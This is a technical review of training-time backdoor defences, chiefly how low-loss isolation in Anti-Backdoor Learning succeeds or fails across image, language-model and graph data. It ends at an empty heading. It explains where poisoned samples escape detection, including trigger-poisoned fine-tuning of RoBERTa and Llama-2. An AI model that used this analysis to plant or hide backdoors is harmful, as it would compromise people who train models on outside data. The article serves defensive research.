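# When early training loss fails to isolate poisoned training samples

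## How low-loss isolation works and how it is scored

In a backdoor attack, an attacker slips examples into a machine-learning model's training data. These examples all contain a chosen pattern, the trigger, and have the same label, the target class. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but outputs the target class whenever the trigger is present. The attack threatens anyone who trains on data from sources they do not control, such as the open web or an outside supplier.

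One family of defences acts during training and relies on the observation that a network often fits poisoned examples sooner than clean ones. The defender trains briefly, measures the loss on each example, and sets aside those with the lowest loss as suspected poisons. This step is called low-loss isolation, and the rest of the defence depends on which examples it sets aside. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for the family with a method of the same name, abbreviated ABL.

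CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. In the BadNets attack that Li and colleagues tested, an attacker adds a small grid, the trigger, to 5,000 of these photographs and changes their labels to "airplane". A frog altered this way is a dirty-label poison, because its label is false. A clean-label poison would be a real airplane with the grid added and its label unchanged. The poisoned share of the training set is the poison rate ρ, here 10%. A network trained on this data without a defence assigned every test image with the trigger to the target class, an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Its clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on test images without the trigger, was 85.43%, compared with 89.12% after training on clean data. At a poison rate of 0.5%, or 250 images, four of six attacks still came close to 100% ASR.

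### Why poisons have a low loss early in training

The loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to an example's label. It is about 2.3 when the network assigns equal probability to each of ten classes, and 0 when it assigns the label a probability of 1.

Li and colleagues trained a small image network, WideResNet-16-1, on nine versions of CIFAR-10, each poisoned by a different attack at a poison rate of 10%. In all nine cases, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six attacks, the loss on the poisons was close to zero after two epochs, or passes through the training set. It fell more slowly for SIG, which lays stripes over images that keep their correct labels, and for two attacks that target the network's internal features. The loss on the poisons also fell faster for stronger attacks and,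 in a comparison of BadNets at 1%, 5% and 10%, for higher poison rates.

The network can fit a BadNets poison with one feature, the grid, which looks the same in 5,000 images and always goes with the same label. Fitting a photograph of a frog takes features that separate frogs from cats and deer in many poses and settings, and some frogs are hard to fit. Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot easily avoid making poisons easy to learn, since a trigger that the network learns slowly is either weak or requires more poisons. The argument is persuasive for a patch like the grid, but it concerns only the trigger, and some clean images are also easy to fit.

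Li and colleagues considered and rejected a simple filter that would stop training at epoch 5, discard the images with the lowest loss and start again. Their curves show averages, so individual poisons can keep a high loss while the average is near zero, and two of the stronger attacks, Trojan and Dynamic, succeed with only 50 or 100 poisons. Waiting longer does not help either, because many clean images also have a low loss after about epoch 20. ABL therefore changes the training itself to keep the losses of poisons and clean images apart for longer, and later uses the isolated images to repair the model.

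### The algorithm

ABL takes 100 epochs in its standard configuration. For the first 20, the network trains on the whole poisoned set with a modified loss that Li and colleagues call local gradient ascent (LGA):

LGA loss = mean over all training examples of sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, and the sign function equals +1 when ℓ is above the threshold γ and −1 when it is below. Above the threshold, training proceeds as usual. Below it, the expression is negative, so the optimiser raises the cross-entropy instead of lowering it. Li and colleagues set γ = 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% on the label. Too large a value would stop the network from learning the clean task, and too small a value would let the loss on clean images fall as low as the loss on poisoned ones. At γ = 0 the rule reduces to ordinary training, since cross-entropy is never negative, and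 about three quarters of the images isolated on CIFAR-10 with this setting were clean.

At epoch 20, the turning epoch, the defender computes the loss of every training image and moves the 1% with the lowest loss into a suspect set. The share of the training data moved is the isolation rate p; on CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images. This step took Li and colleagues under four minutes. The final ASR does not seem very sensitive to the timing. Across turning epochs of 10, 20, 30 and 40, it ranged from 1.12% to 4.05% against BadNets and from 18.46% to 25.33% against Dynamic. ABL splits the data by loss only once and never revises the suspect set, which a later defence paper, *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, describes as static.

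The model then trains normally for sixty epochs, with the usual image augmentations, to recover the clean accuracy that LGA held down. The backdoor survives this training. The code repository for *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) includes a log of twenty such epochs, run before unlearning. The ASR is 100% after every epoch, while clean accuracy rises from 92.23% to 93.24%. According to the paper, this phase uses the full training set, but the log shows 774 batches of 64, or about 49,500 images, so the run apparently left out the 500 suspects, which did not weaken the backdoor.

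The last 20 epochs are for unlearning, that is, for training that raises the loss on the isolated images in order to break the link between trigger and target class. Li and colleagues call the loss for this stage global gradient ascent:

unlearning loss = (mean of ℓ over the kept examples) − (mean of ℓ over the isolated examples)

The first term continues ordinary training on the images the defender kept. The second raises the loss on the isolated images, with no threshold at which it stops.

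The 500 isolated images can undo the influence of the 4,500 poisons still in the kept set because each term is a mean, with a total weight of 1 however many images it covers. If all 500 isolated images are poisons, then poisons make up the whole of the second term but only 4,500/49,500 of the first, about 9%. At equal loss, the pressure to unlearn the trigger is therefore eleven times the pressure to relearn it. What the network unlearns on the 500 carries over to the other poisons because they all share one trigger and one target class. That transfer should be weaker when the trigger varies from image to image, as it does in Dynamic, which kept an ASR of 18.46% under ABL.

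In the repository's log, unlearning cuts the ASR from 100% to 15.84% after one epoch and to 0.16% after four, while clean accuracy falls from 93.24% to 91.80%. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, which covered ten attacks at a 10% poisoning rate, ABL lowered the average ASR from 97.73% to 7.69%, with an average clean accuracy of 84.76%. The ASR for BadNets fell to 3.04%. The most resistant attack was a composite one, which builds its trigger from a mixture of existing benign features and still had an ASR of 29.81%.

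A network with a low ASR may still respond to the trigger. By the end of the log, the average loss on triggered test images, measured against the target class, has reached 19.3. This corresponds to a probability of about four in a billion for that class, which looks more like the network avoiding the class than ignoring the trigger. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) treats the same two-term objective as a standard method and calls this problem "trigger shifting". Pushing the target class down raises the relative likelihood of the others, so the trigger may still steer inputs towards a different class. ASR doesn't measure this because it counts only predictions of the target class.

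### What the sign in LGA acts on

The LGA formula is ambiguous, and the isolation step depends on how it is read. As printed, the sign is inside the mean, and Li and colleagues write that LGA should "trap the loss value of each example" around γ. Taken literally, this means the sign is set separately for each image, so a poison whose loss falls below 0.5 is pushed back up just as a clean image would be. By epoch 20, the losses of the poisons and the easier clean images would hover around the same value, though the poisons would have reached it first. Hard clean images would still have higher losses, but the lowest 1% would depend largely on which images' losses happened to be dipping when the defender ranked them. However, Li and colleagues also write in the same passage that the poisons "escape" the constraint, which they could not do for long if the sign were set separately for each image.

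The switch can instead act on the average loss of a batch, the group of images that the network processes in one training step. If a tenth of the batch is poisons with a loss near 0 and the clean images have an average loss c, the batch average is 0.9c, which reaches 0.5 when c is about 0.56. Training then holds the clean images' average loss near 0.56. The poisons' losses were already near 0 before the switch flipped, and they stay there. The upward push also applies to the poisons but hardly moves them, because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the network's raw score for the label has size 1 − e^(−ℓ), which is 0.01 at a loss ℓ of 0.01 and 0.43 at a loss of 0.56. Unlike a switch on each example, a switch on the batch average therefore produces a lasting gap between poisons and clean images.

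Several pieces of evidence suggest that LGA compares the threshold with the batch-average loss. Li and colleagues plotted the loss on the true poisons and the true clean images for γ = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and the gap widened as γ grew, as it should if the threshold holds up only the loss on clean images. They also note that the flooding loss |ℓ − b| + b, an older remedy for overfitting, can replace LGA, and it performed about as well in their tests. Flooding normally uses the batch average, and with the same averaging its gradient is identical to LGA's, because both equal the ordinary gradient multiplied by the sign of the loss minus the threshold. They released ABL in PyTorch, whose standard cross-entropy function returns the batch average by default, so coding the formula directly would apply the sign to the average loss.

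Other researchers' versions of the loss do not settle whether it is averaged over the batch. The *defense.nab* documentation page in BackdoorBench, a public toolkit of attacks and defences, covers a later defence that borrows LGA to find poisons. The page gives the flooding form of the loss without specifying what the loss averages over. *XGBD* (2023), a study of backdoor detection in graph data, followed ABL's released code but printed the loss as (loss − γ) · loss, with no sign function. Taken literally, that expression is a different objective with its minimum at γ/2, so the omission is probably a slip. *MADE* (Lin, Li and Wang, 2024), a defence for networks that classify graphs, dropped the sign function on purpose because it can impede convergence in such models, and ranked examples by plain cross-entropy instead. On balance, the batch average is the likelier reading, and it more easily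 explains ABL's reported success at isolation.

### Precision, recall and the false positive rate

Precision is the share of isolated examples that are poisoned. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned examples that the defender isolates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean examples that the defender isolates. Papers often report only one of the three, but a reader who knows ρ and p can work out the other two.

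Let the training set contain N examples. It then has ρN poisons, and the defender isolates pN examples, of which precision × pN are poisons. Dividing by the number of all poisons gives

recall = precision × p/ρ

The isolated set also contains (1 − precision) × pN clean examples. The training set has (1 − ρ)N clean examples in all, so

FPR = p × (1 − precision)/(1 − ρ)

Since neither precision nor recall can exceed 1, the first identity also puts a ceiling on each:

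precision ≤ min(1, ρ/p)

recall ≤ min(1, p/ρ)

Isolating fewer examples than there are poisons misses some poisons, while isolating more takes in clean examples. As Lin and colleagues point out, precision and recall are always equal at p = ρ, and only there can both reach 100%. As a baseline, random selection has on average a precision of ρ, a recall of p and an FPR of p, so a precision of 50% at a poison rate of 50% is no better than chance.

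Lin and colleagues mistakenly write "max" instead of "min" in these ceilings and swap the two ratios. One of their tables also swaps the headings "recall" and "precision". With the headings corrected, their figures fit the identities exactly. The figures come from AIDS, a data set of 2,000 molecular graphs, with ρ = 10% and loss as the only criterion for isolation. The FPR column below is calculated from the formula.

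| Isolation rate p | Precision | Highest possible precision | Recall | Highest possible recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37.0% | 100% | 18.5% | 50% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 38.0% | 100% | 38.0% | 100% | 6.9% |
| 15% | 39.3% | 66.7% | 59.0% | 100% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 38.0% | 50% | 76.0% | 100% | 13.8% |

Recall quadruples from the top row to the bottom row, although the ranking stays the same. Precision stays at about 38%, so the poisons are spread roughly evenly through the lowest-loss fifth of the data, and recall rises only because more examples are isolated. A reader who saw only the 76% might think the method fairly successful, but would probably dismiss it after seeing only the 37%.

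ABL's standard setting is at the other extreme, with high precision and very low recall. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. At ρ = 10%, 5,000 of them are poisons and 45,000 are clean, and p = 1% isolates 500. If all 500 are poisons, as Li and colleagues measured for BadNets, precision is 100% and the FPR is 0. Recall is only 10%, the most that this isolation rate allows, and 4,500 poisons remain in the training set. If the ranking fails completely and all 500 isolated images are clean, precision and recall are both 0, but the FPR is still only 500/45,000, or 1.1%. A low FPR is therefore very weak evidence that the isolation worked when p is small.

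### Isolating to unlearn and isolating to delete

A recall of 10% would not help a defender who planned to delete the suspected samples and retrain. The 4,500 remaining poisons make up 9.1% of the reduced training set, only slightly less than the original 10%. Li and colleagues tested this approach on BadNets by isolating 1% of the training images with ABL, discarding them and retraining from scratch, and the new model's ASR was 100%. Nine other treatments, including adding noise to the isolated images, shuffling their labels and fine-tuning the model on the remaining images, left the ASR above 99.9%. ABL's unlearning reduced it to 3.04% with the same isolation rate.

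Deletion worked far better at an isolation rate of 20%. Retraining without the isolated images gave an ASR of 11.21% and a clean accuracy of 86.02%. The isolated set is then large enough to hold all 5,000 poisons, but it contains 10,000 images, so at least half of them must be clean. Deletion requires high recall because most of the attacks Li and colleagues tested came close to full strength with about 250 poisons in CIFAR-10. A defender facing 5,000 poisons would therefore have to remove about 95% of them before such an attack began to weaken.

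For deletion, recall decides whether the defence works, and poor precision discards clean training data. For unlearning, precision matters more than recall. A clean image in the isolated set does harm because the unlearning loss drives up the network's error on it too, while a missed poisoned image matters less if it shares its trigger with those the defender caught. ABL therefore accepts a recall of 10% and assumes an isolation rate p well below the poison rate. In tests with p from 1% to 20%, higher rates reduced the ASR further but also lowered clean accuracy, and rates below 5% worked reasonably well against all six attacks. At 50% poisoning, where p = 1% limits recall to 2%, ABL still cut the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 4.98%, though it did less well against other attacks.

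Not knowing the poisoning rate ρ also hurts a defender who plans to delete the isolated examples more than one who plans to unlearn them. An isolation rate p of 1% allows perfect precision whenever at least 1% of the data are poisoned, so a defender who plans to unlearn can fix p in advance for a wide range of cases. A defender who plans to delete has to set p at least as high as ρ to remove all the poison, and even with a perfect ranking, setting p above ρ discards clean examples.

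## Clean examples that are fit as fast as poisons

Poisons can have a much lower average loss than clean images without having the lowest losses in the training set. Low-loss isolation depends on a cutoff, the loss t below which a share p of the training set falls. Let B(t) be the share of poisons with a loss below t, and C(t) the share of clean examples with a loss below t. The cutoff is the value of t that solves

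ρ · B(t) + (1 − ρ) · C(t) = p

and precision is ρ · B(t)/p. When p is small, precision depends mostly on the lowest tail of the clean distribution, the few clean images that the network finds easiest. When p is close to ρ, the upper tail of the poisons matters too, because every poison above the cutoff leaves a place for a clean image.

Clean images can also make up most of the isolated set because there are more of them. Li and colleagues trained a network without LGA on CIFAR-10 with 10% BadNets poisons and isolated the 500 images with the lowest loss at epoch 20. Precision was 26%, so the set contained about 130 poisons and 370 clean images, or 2.6% of all poisons and 0.8% of all clean images. A poison was therefore about three times as likely as a clean image to be isolated, but the training data had nine clean images for every poison.

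Some clean images have a lower loss than some images with a trigger. One likely reason is that a dirty-label poison contains conflicting evidence. A frog with the grid still looks like a frog, which counts against the label "airplane", while everything in an ordinary photograph of a truck supports the label "truck". Once the network has learned to recognise trucks, it can be more confident about the easiest truck images than about many poisons.

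*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) found the same overlap with a larger network, ResNet18, and the Blend attack, which mixes a second image faintly into the whole photograph. Zhao and Wressnegger ranked the training images by reverse cross-entropy, which for a single label equals a constant times (1 − the probability of that label). This gives the same order as ordinary cross-entropy, so the result applies to low-loss isolation. Most of the low-loss images were poisons, but some clean images had similar losses, and no fixed threshold could separate the two groups.

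### When to make the split

Before training, all the losses are about equal, so ranking them doesn't separate poisons from clean images. By about epoch 20 of ordinary training, many clean images have losses as low as the poisons'. The split therefore works best in a window between these two points. The window starts later if the network learns the attack slowly, and ends sooner if the clean task is easy. A defender doesn't know which losses belong to poisons, and so can't directly observe when the window starts or ends.

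LGA is meant to prolong the period in which poisoned examples have lower loss than clean ones. Li and colleagues make the split when the average training loss levels off, and recommend a point 20% to 30% of the way through training. Moving the split between epochs 10 and 40 made little difference to the final ASR, which ranged from 3.66% to 5.04% for Trojan and from 16.23% to 19.87% for Blend. Clean accuracy was lower with a split at epoch 40 than at epoch 20, by 1.8 points for BadNets and 2.5 points for Blend. These figures describe the finished model, so they are only indirect evidence about which images the defender isolated at each epoch.

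### What the threshold γ changes

Li and colleagues measured isolation precision with and without LGA on three data sets, including GTSRB (traffic-sign photographs) and a small part of ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). In every test, they used BadNets at a 10% poison rate and isolated the 1% of samples with the lowest loss at epoch 20.

| Data set | Classes | Training images | Learning rate | Precision without LGA | Precision with γ = 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 |
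|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 0.1 | 26% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 39,252 | 0.01 | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 12 | 12,406 | 0.1 | 21% | 100% |

The 89% precision on GTSRB is surprisingly high. Traffic signs are the easiest of the three tasks, with about 98% clean accuracy after ordinary training, compared with 89% to 90% on the other two. On an easy task, more clean images should reach a very low loss by epoch 20, which should lower precision.

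The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could explain the result. Li and colleagues made it ten times smaller for GTSRB, so after 20 epochs the network may have been at an earlier stage of fitting the clean images, which would put the split inside the window.

The number of classes is another possible explanation. At a 10% poison rate, GTSRB has about 3,900 poisons, while its average class has about 900 images. CIFAR-10 has as many poisons as images in an average class, and the ImageNet subset has 1.2 times as many. A trigger is more useful for the network to learn first when it appears in four classes' worth of images. Li and colleagues do not explain the figure, and their tests can't separate the two possibilities. Repeating the CIFAR-10 run with a learning rate of 0.01 would help tell them apart.

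With LGA, precision was 100% at all three thresholds, so raising γ above 0.5 could not improve it. Raising γ did widen the gap between the average losses, but at γ = 1.5 the losses fluctuated more and training became less stable. Larger gradients probably contribute to this. The gradient with respect to the label's raw score has size 0.39 at a loss of 0.5 and 0.78 at a loss of 1.5, so a network held near the higher threshold takes larger steps as it keeps reversing direction.

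Preventing very low losses isn't enough by itself. Li and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 with a somewhat lower one to discourage extreme confidence. They then isolated the images the network was most confident about. This defence did much worse than ABL against Trojan, Blend and Dynamic. They suggest this may be because the network was similarly confident about clean and poisoned images. Label smoothing limits confidence on both kinds of image, whereas LGA keeps the loss on clean images from getting very low after the poisons have been fitted.

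The 100% figures come from an easy test. BadNets has a small, fixed trigger, and on CIFAR-10 the defender needed only 500 of the 5,000 poisons to have the lowest losses. The other 4,500 could have had any loss above the cutoff without changing the result.

### Isolating most of the poisons

In *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023) report a harder test of the ranking, in which they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and counted the poisons and clean images that ABL isolated. The table covers the five dirty-label attacks, all at a poison rate of 5% (2,500 poisons and 47,500 clean images). Its last three columns are calculated from the recall and FPR.

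| Attack | Recall | FPR | Precision | Images isolated | Poisons missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.76% | 0.68% | 88% | 2,690 | 131 |
| Blend | 87.68% | 0.64% | 88% | 2,500 | 308 |
| Refool | 87.48% | 0.65% | 88% | 2,500 | 313 |
| Dynamic | 93.00% | 1.42% | 78% | 3,000 | 175 |
| Trojan | 88.44% | 2.18% | 68% | 3,250 | 289 |

Because there are 19 clean images for every poison, even an FPR of 2.18% for Trojan amounts to more than 1,000 clean images, almost a third of everything isolated.

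Chen and colleagues do not give ABL's isolation rate, but the number of isolated images implies that it was between 5.0% and 6.5%. ABL's usual rate of 1% would have limited recall to 20%. For Blend and Refool, the implied rate matches the true poison rate almost exactly. A defender would not normally know the true rate, so the figures measure how well the ranking works when the cutoff is roughly right.

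They are also compatible with the 100% precision that Li and colleagues measured for BadNets, because the 500 images with the lowest loss can all be poisons even if the next 2,000 include several hundred clean ones. Chen and colleagues attribute ABL's errors partly to poisons that keep a high loss and partly to differences in average loss between classes. The missed poisons are a serious problem for a defender who deletes the suspects, because a few hundred can be enough for a strong attack.

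### Triggers that cover the whole image

Blend and Refool had the lowest recall in the table. Both spread the trigger across the image, Refool by adding a reflection to the photograph. Li and colleagues had already suspected that such triggers are harder to isolate and unlearn, because they blend into the background and resemble artefacts that also occur in clean photographs. The network then has a less distinctive feature to learn, and some clean images may share it.

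The final ASRs support this for Blend but not for SIG, the striped trigger that Li and colleagues put in the same group. After ABL, Blend's ASR was still 16.23% on CIFAR-10, 24.59% on GTSRB and 21.42% on the ImageNet subset, while that of BadNets never exceeded 3.04%. ABL reduced SIG's ASR to 0.09% on CIFAR-10 and 0.18% on the ImageNet subset, so covering the whole image is evidently not enough to defeat the method.

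Zhao and Wressnegger found more severe failures at a 10% poison rate. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger and harder set of photographs, Blend still had an ASR of 99.99% after ABL, although ABL reduced the ASR of each of the five other attacks to 1.68% or less. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly and adds no visible pattern, still had an ASR of 55.81%. ABL reduced WaNet's ASR to 4.14% on the smaller WideResNet-16-1, the network that Li and colleagues used.

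Zhao and Wressnegger did not report ABL's isolation precision, so the failures could come from either isolation or unlearning. One would expect the ASR to hardly change if the isolated set contained almost no poisons. Their results for D-ST, another defence that splits the training data, offer some indirect support for this explanation. On Tiny-ImageNet, D-ST caught more than 90% of the poisons for four attacks but only 3.4% for Blend, so Blend's poisons seem hard to find. The WaNet result is less stable. Chen and colleagues also ran ABL against WaNet on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, at a 5% poison rate, and got a final ASR of 2.23%. The lower poison rate should, if anything, have made the poisons slower to fit, so differences in implementation may matter as much as the attack.

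### Pretrained language models

The observation that networks fit poisons before clean examples comes from image classifiers trained from scratch. A pretrained language model has already learned from large amounts of general text before a developer fine-tunes it (trains it further) on a smaller set of task-specific examples, so it may need to learn very little more to do the clean task.

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, adapted ABL to pretrained language models and measured the precision of the lowest-loss 1%.

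| Time of the split | Precision with γ = 0.5 | Precision with γ = 1.0 | Precision with γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After epoch 1 | 2.1% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| After epoch 5 | 11.7% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| After epoch 10 | 13.5% | 15.3% | 15.6% |

If the poison rate was 5%, as in most of Tang and colleagues' experiments, random selection would have a precision of 5%. The best result is about three times that, and the worst is less than half of it. Unlearning with such a set did little to stop the attack. Tang and colleagues tried two sizes of the language model RoBERTa on two collections of film reviews, with either a meaningless word or an irrelevant sentence as the trigger. Across the eight combinations, the ASR after ABL ranged from 67% to 91%.

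They argue that the upper layers of a pretrained model already contain the meaning needed for the original task, which makes that task easier to learn than the backdoor. This could push precision below chance. Suppose that, early in fine-tuning, the model assigns a probability of 90% to the correct sentiment of a review and has not yet learned the trigger. A clean review then has a loss of 0.11. A negative review that the attacker has relabelled as positive has a loss of 2.3, because the model gives the false label a probability of only 10%. The poisons therefore have some of the highest losses in the training set.

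This also reverses the effect of waiting. A long delay lets more clean images reach a low loss, but with the language models, precision rose from the first epoch to the tenth at every threshold, as expected if the model learned the trigger only after the clean task.

Another defence gives some independent evidence for this order of learning. It restricts the model's capacity, the number of training steps and the learning rate to try to stop training before the model learns the trigger. In Tang and colleagues' tests on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the defence kept a clean accuracy of 92.54% and reduced the ASR of the word trigger to 16.35%. With a sentence as the trigger, the ASR was still 52.15%. The model can evidently learn most of the clean task before it learns some triggers, but this order is less clear for others.

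The thresholds may also partly explain ABL's poor results. Tang and colleagues took their values of γ from the image experiments, but their tasks have only two classes. A model that assigns 50% to each class has a loss of 0.69, so with γ at 1.0 or 1.5, LGA would start by making the model worse than guessing. Even γ = 0.5 corresponds to a probability of only 61% on the correct label, compared with 50% for guessing. Lower thresholds might have worked better, although they would not change the order in which the model learns the examples.

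The loss gap does exist in the lower layers of these models. Tang and colleagues froze RoBERTa and trained small classifiers on the output of its individual layers. Classifiers on the lower layers fitted poisons within a few hundred steps but still had a high loss on clean examples, because those layers represent words and phrases better than overall meaning. Their defence attaches a small classifier to the first layer and gives little or no weight to examples that it fits easily. With this defence, the ASR was between 3.6% and 7.7% in the same eight combinations. The ASR rose when they moved the classifier up to layers 4 to 6, which fits their explanation. They saw a similar difference in the lower layers of an image network pretrained on ImageNet. Low-loss isolation may therefore also struggle when a developer fine-tunes a pretrained image model, but they did not test ABL in that setting.

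*SEEP* (2024) found training dynamics more useful for detecting poisons in text classification. It scores each example by the model's confidence in the label across training, and most poisons have high average confidence. In an experiment with BERT, another pretrained language model, it took the top-scoring 1% as its first suspects. It then searched for examples with similar internal representations, because confidence alone could not separate clean and poisoned examples where the two mixed. This result is hard to reconcile with a precision below 16%. However, *SEEP* uses a different score, based on inverse probabilities over the whole course of training, so a poison that the model learns late can still stand out. This suggests that some uses of the loss don't fail in the way early isolation does.

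*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes the gradient that each example produces in the output layer of Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, before fine-tuning begins. It flags examples whose gradients spread evenly over many directions. The reasoning resembles Tang and colleagues': clean examples mostly reinforce what the model learned in pretraining, while poisons must also train it to link a trigger to a response. At a 10% poison rate, the method found every poison in four question-answering datasets. On one of these, WebQA, the reported scores imply that 42% to 46% of the flagged examples were clean.

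Zhao and colleagues compared their method with four other defences, none of which isolates examples by low loss. Unlike relabelled film reviews, their poisoned answers all end with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. A model would assign this text a very low probability before fine-tuning and a very high one once it had learned the attack. The loss on these poisons should therefore start high and fall quickly, so the timing of the split would probably matter a lot. There appear to be no direct measurements of low-loss isolation on generative models of this size.

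### Graph data

Networks that classify graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds, are usually trained from scratch, but loss does not reliably separate their poisoned samples from clean ones either. Lin and colleagues applied ABL's isolation step to four sets of graphs, each with a poison rate of 10%. Precision was 92.92% on ENZYMES and 89.97% on PROTEINS, but 34.00% on AIDS and 10.11% on PROTEINS_full, the last of which is no better than random selection. The sets are small, and ENZYMES has only 600 graphs, about 60 of them poisoned, so a few graphs can noticeably change the precision.

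Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the loss falling at a similar rate on poisoned and clean graphs. However, the training curves they show as evidence are for PROTEINS, where about 90% of the graphs isolated for their low loss were poisoned, even though the average losses of poisoned and clean graphs hardly differed. The reverse happened on CIFAR-10 without LGA, where the average losses were far apart but most of the isolated images were clean.

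The poisons in PROTEINS_full were easy to find by comparing neighbouring nodes. The attack had connected unlike nodes, and the average similarity between neighbours was 0.81 in poisoned graphs and 0.99 in clean ones. Lin and colleagues raised precision from 10.11% to 92.1% by selecting graphs with unusual similarity scores first and using low loss only to fill the remaining places.

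## Very low poison rates

Most of the tests described so far used poison rates of 5% or 10%, but many attacks succeed with far fewer poisons. At such low rates, low-loss isolation can fail for two reasons. If the defender isolates more images than there are poisons, the rest are clean, so precision is low even if the ranking is perfect. The ranking also tends to get worse, because a network that rarely sees the trigger takes longer to learn it and fits more of the clean images in the meantime.

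### How far the isolation rate limits precision

At a poison rate of 0.3%, CIFAR-10 contains 150 poisoned images. ABL's standard isolation rate of 1% sets aside 500 images, so at least 350 of them must be clean and precision cannot exceed 30%. At an isolation rate of 5%, the limit is 6%. Recall can still reach 100%, so low recall at these settings is due to how the samples were ranked.

Low precision does not necessarily prevent unlearning, because ABL's unlearning loss gives the isolated and the kept images equal total weight. With precision q, poisons make up a share q of the isolated set and (ρ − pq)/(1 − p) of the kept set. At equal loss, the pressure to unlearn the trigger exceeds the pressure to relearn it when

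q > (ρ − pq)/(1 − p)

which simplifies to q > ρ. The isolated set therefore only has to contain a larger share of poisons than a random sample would. With a perfect ranking at ρ = 0.3% and p = 5%, all 150 poisons are in the isolated set and none are left to teach the network the trigger again. However, 94% of the isolated images are clean, so clean accuracy may suffer.

### Why the loss on rare poisons falls later

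At a poison rate of 0.3%, a batch of 128 images contains 0.4 poisons on average, and about two thirds of batches contain none. At 5%, the average is 6.4 and almost every batch has at least one. The network updates on the average gradient of the batch, so a lone poison contributes only 1/128 of it, and the next batch usually has no poison to reinforce the trigger. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found a related problem while developing *ASSET*, which detects poisons by deliberately driving up the loss on suspicious data. A step based on a batch's average loss tends to overlook the few poisons in it.

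An attack with few poisons can still succeed because the backdoor has all of training to form. But a defender who splits the data at epoch 10 or 20 needs the network to have learned the trigger by then. For each poisoned image, the network sees an average of 19 clean images at a poison rate of 5%, and 332 at 0.3%. Even if it needs the same number of poisoned images to learn the trigger at both rates, at the lower rate it will have trained far more on the clean task by the time it does.

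LGA may not help much at very low poison rates. If its switch acts on the batch average, as seems likely, then in a batch with one poisoned image, the 127 clean images largely determine whether training lowers or raises the loss. When their average loss drops below γ, training raises the loss on the poisoned image too, even if the network hasn't fitted it yet. LGA can therefore preserve an existing gap between clean and poisoned losses, but it probably does little to create one.

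A newer defence, described in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), has a milder version of the same weakness. It uses a side branch that absorbs the backdoor during training, to keep it out of the main network. The branch captures the backdoor more quickly at higher poison rates. At 1%, the defence still blocked most of the backdoor, but clean accuracy was relatively low for BadNets and Blend. The paper attributes this to the backdoor being harder to distinguish from easily learned clean features at that rate.

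### A patch trigger at 0.3%

In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested ABL on CIFAR-10 with a dirty-label attack they call Pattern, which places a 6 × 6 pixel patch in the bottom right corner. They trained for 10 epochs and isolated the 5% of images with the lowest loss. Recall was 95% at a poison rate of 5%, but 2% at a poison rate of 0.3%. The attack was almost as strong at the lower rate, where its ASR without a defence was 99%, compared with 100% at the higher rate.

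At 2% recall, the 2,500 images ABL isolated included about 3 of the 150 poisons, a precision of 0.12%. Random selection would find 7 or 8 on average, and 3 or fewer about one time in twenty, so the evidence that the ranking was worse than chance is weak, but the ranking was certainly useless. Deleting the isolated images would leave 147 poisons among 47,500 images, raising the poison rate slightly to 0.31%. Unlearning would work no better, since precision is below ρ.

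Recall fell just as sharply for Freq, an attack whose poisons keep their correct labels. Two later defences, PIPD and ASD, also rely on early loss. At a 0.3% poison rate, PIPD found 0% of the Pattern poisons and ASD found 12%.

ABL did better on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. With the same attack at 0.3%, recall was 43%, almost nine times what random selection would give. Precision was still only 2.6%, and the maximum possible was 6%. ImageNette has about 9,500 training images, so fewer than 30 were poisoned, and ABL found about 12 of them. The number of poisons alone evidently doesn't determine how well the loss ranks them. One possible reason is that the network had fitted fewer clean images by the time of the split, since ten epochs on a dataset a fifth the size of CIFAR-10 involve a fifth as many training steps.

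### Measuring the ranking without a cutoff

Guo and colleagues also measured how well the loss after 10 epochs ranks poisons across the whole training set. They moved a threshold from the lowest loss to the highest, treated every image below it as a suspected poison, and plotted recall against FPR. The area under this curve, AUC₁₀, is the probability that a randomly chosen poison has a lower loss than a randomly chosen clean image. A value of 1 means that every poison has a lower loss than every clean image, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the network tends to fit clean images first.

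The AUC does not depend directly on the poison rate or the isolation rate, so if it falls when poisons are rarer, the ranking must have become worse. For the Pattern attack, the AUC was lower at a poison rate of 0.3% than at 5%, which supports the explanation that the network learns rare triggers more slowly.

The AUC was still above 0.5, which is compatible with a recall of 2% because isolation uses only the low-loss end of the ranking. If every poison has a higher loss than the easiest 30% of clean images and a lower loss than the rest, the AUC is 0.7, but isolating the 5% of samples with the lowest loss finds no poisons.

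Guo and colleagues conclude that at low poison rates the model learns clean samples first. Their AUC results for Pattern support the weaker claim that it learns the easiest clean samples first. The AUC fell below 0.5 only for AdapBlend, an attack that adds triggered images with correct labels so that the model learns the trigger more slowly.

### Better results at 1% and 0.05%

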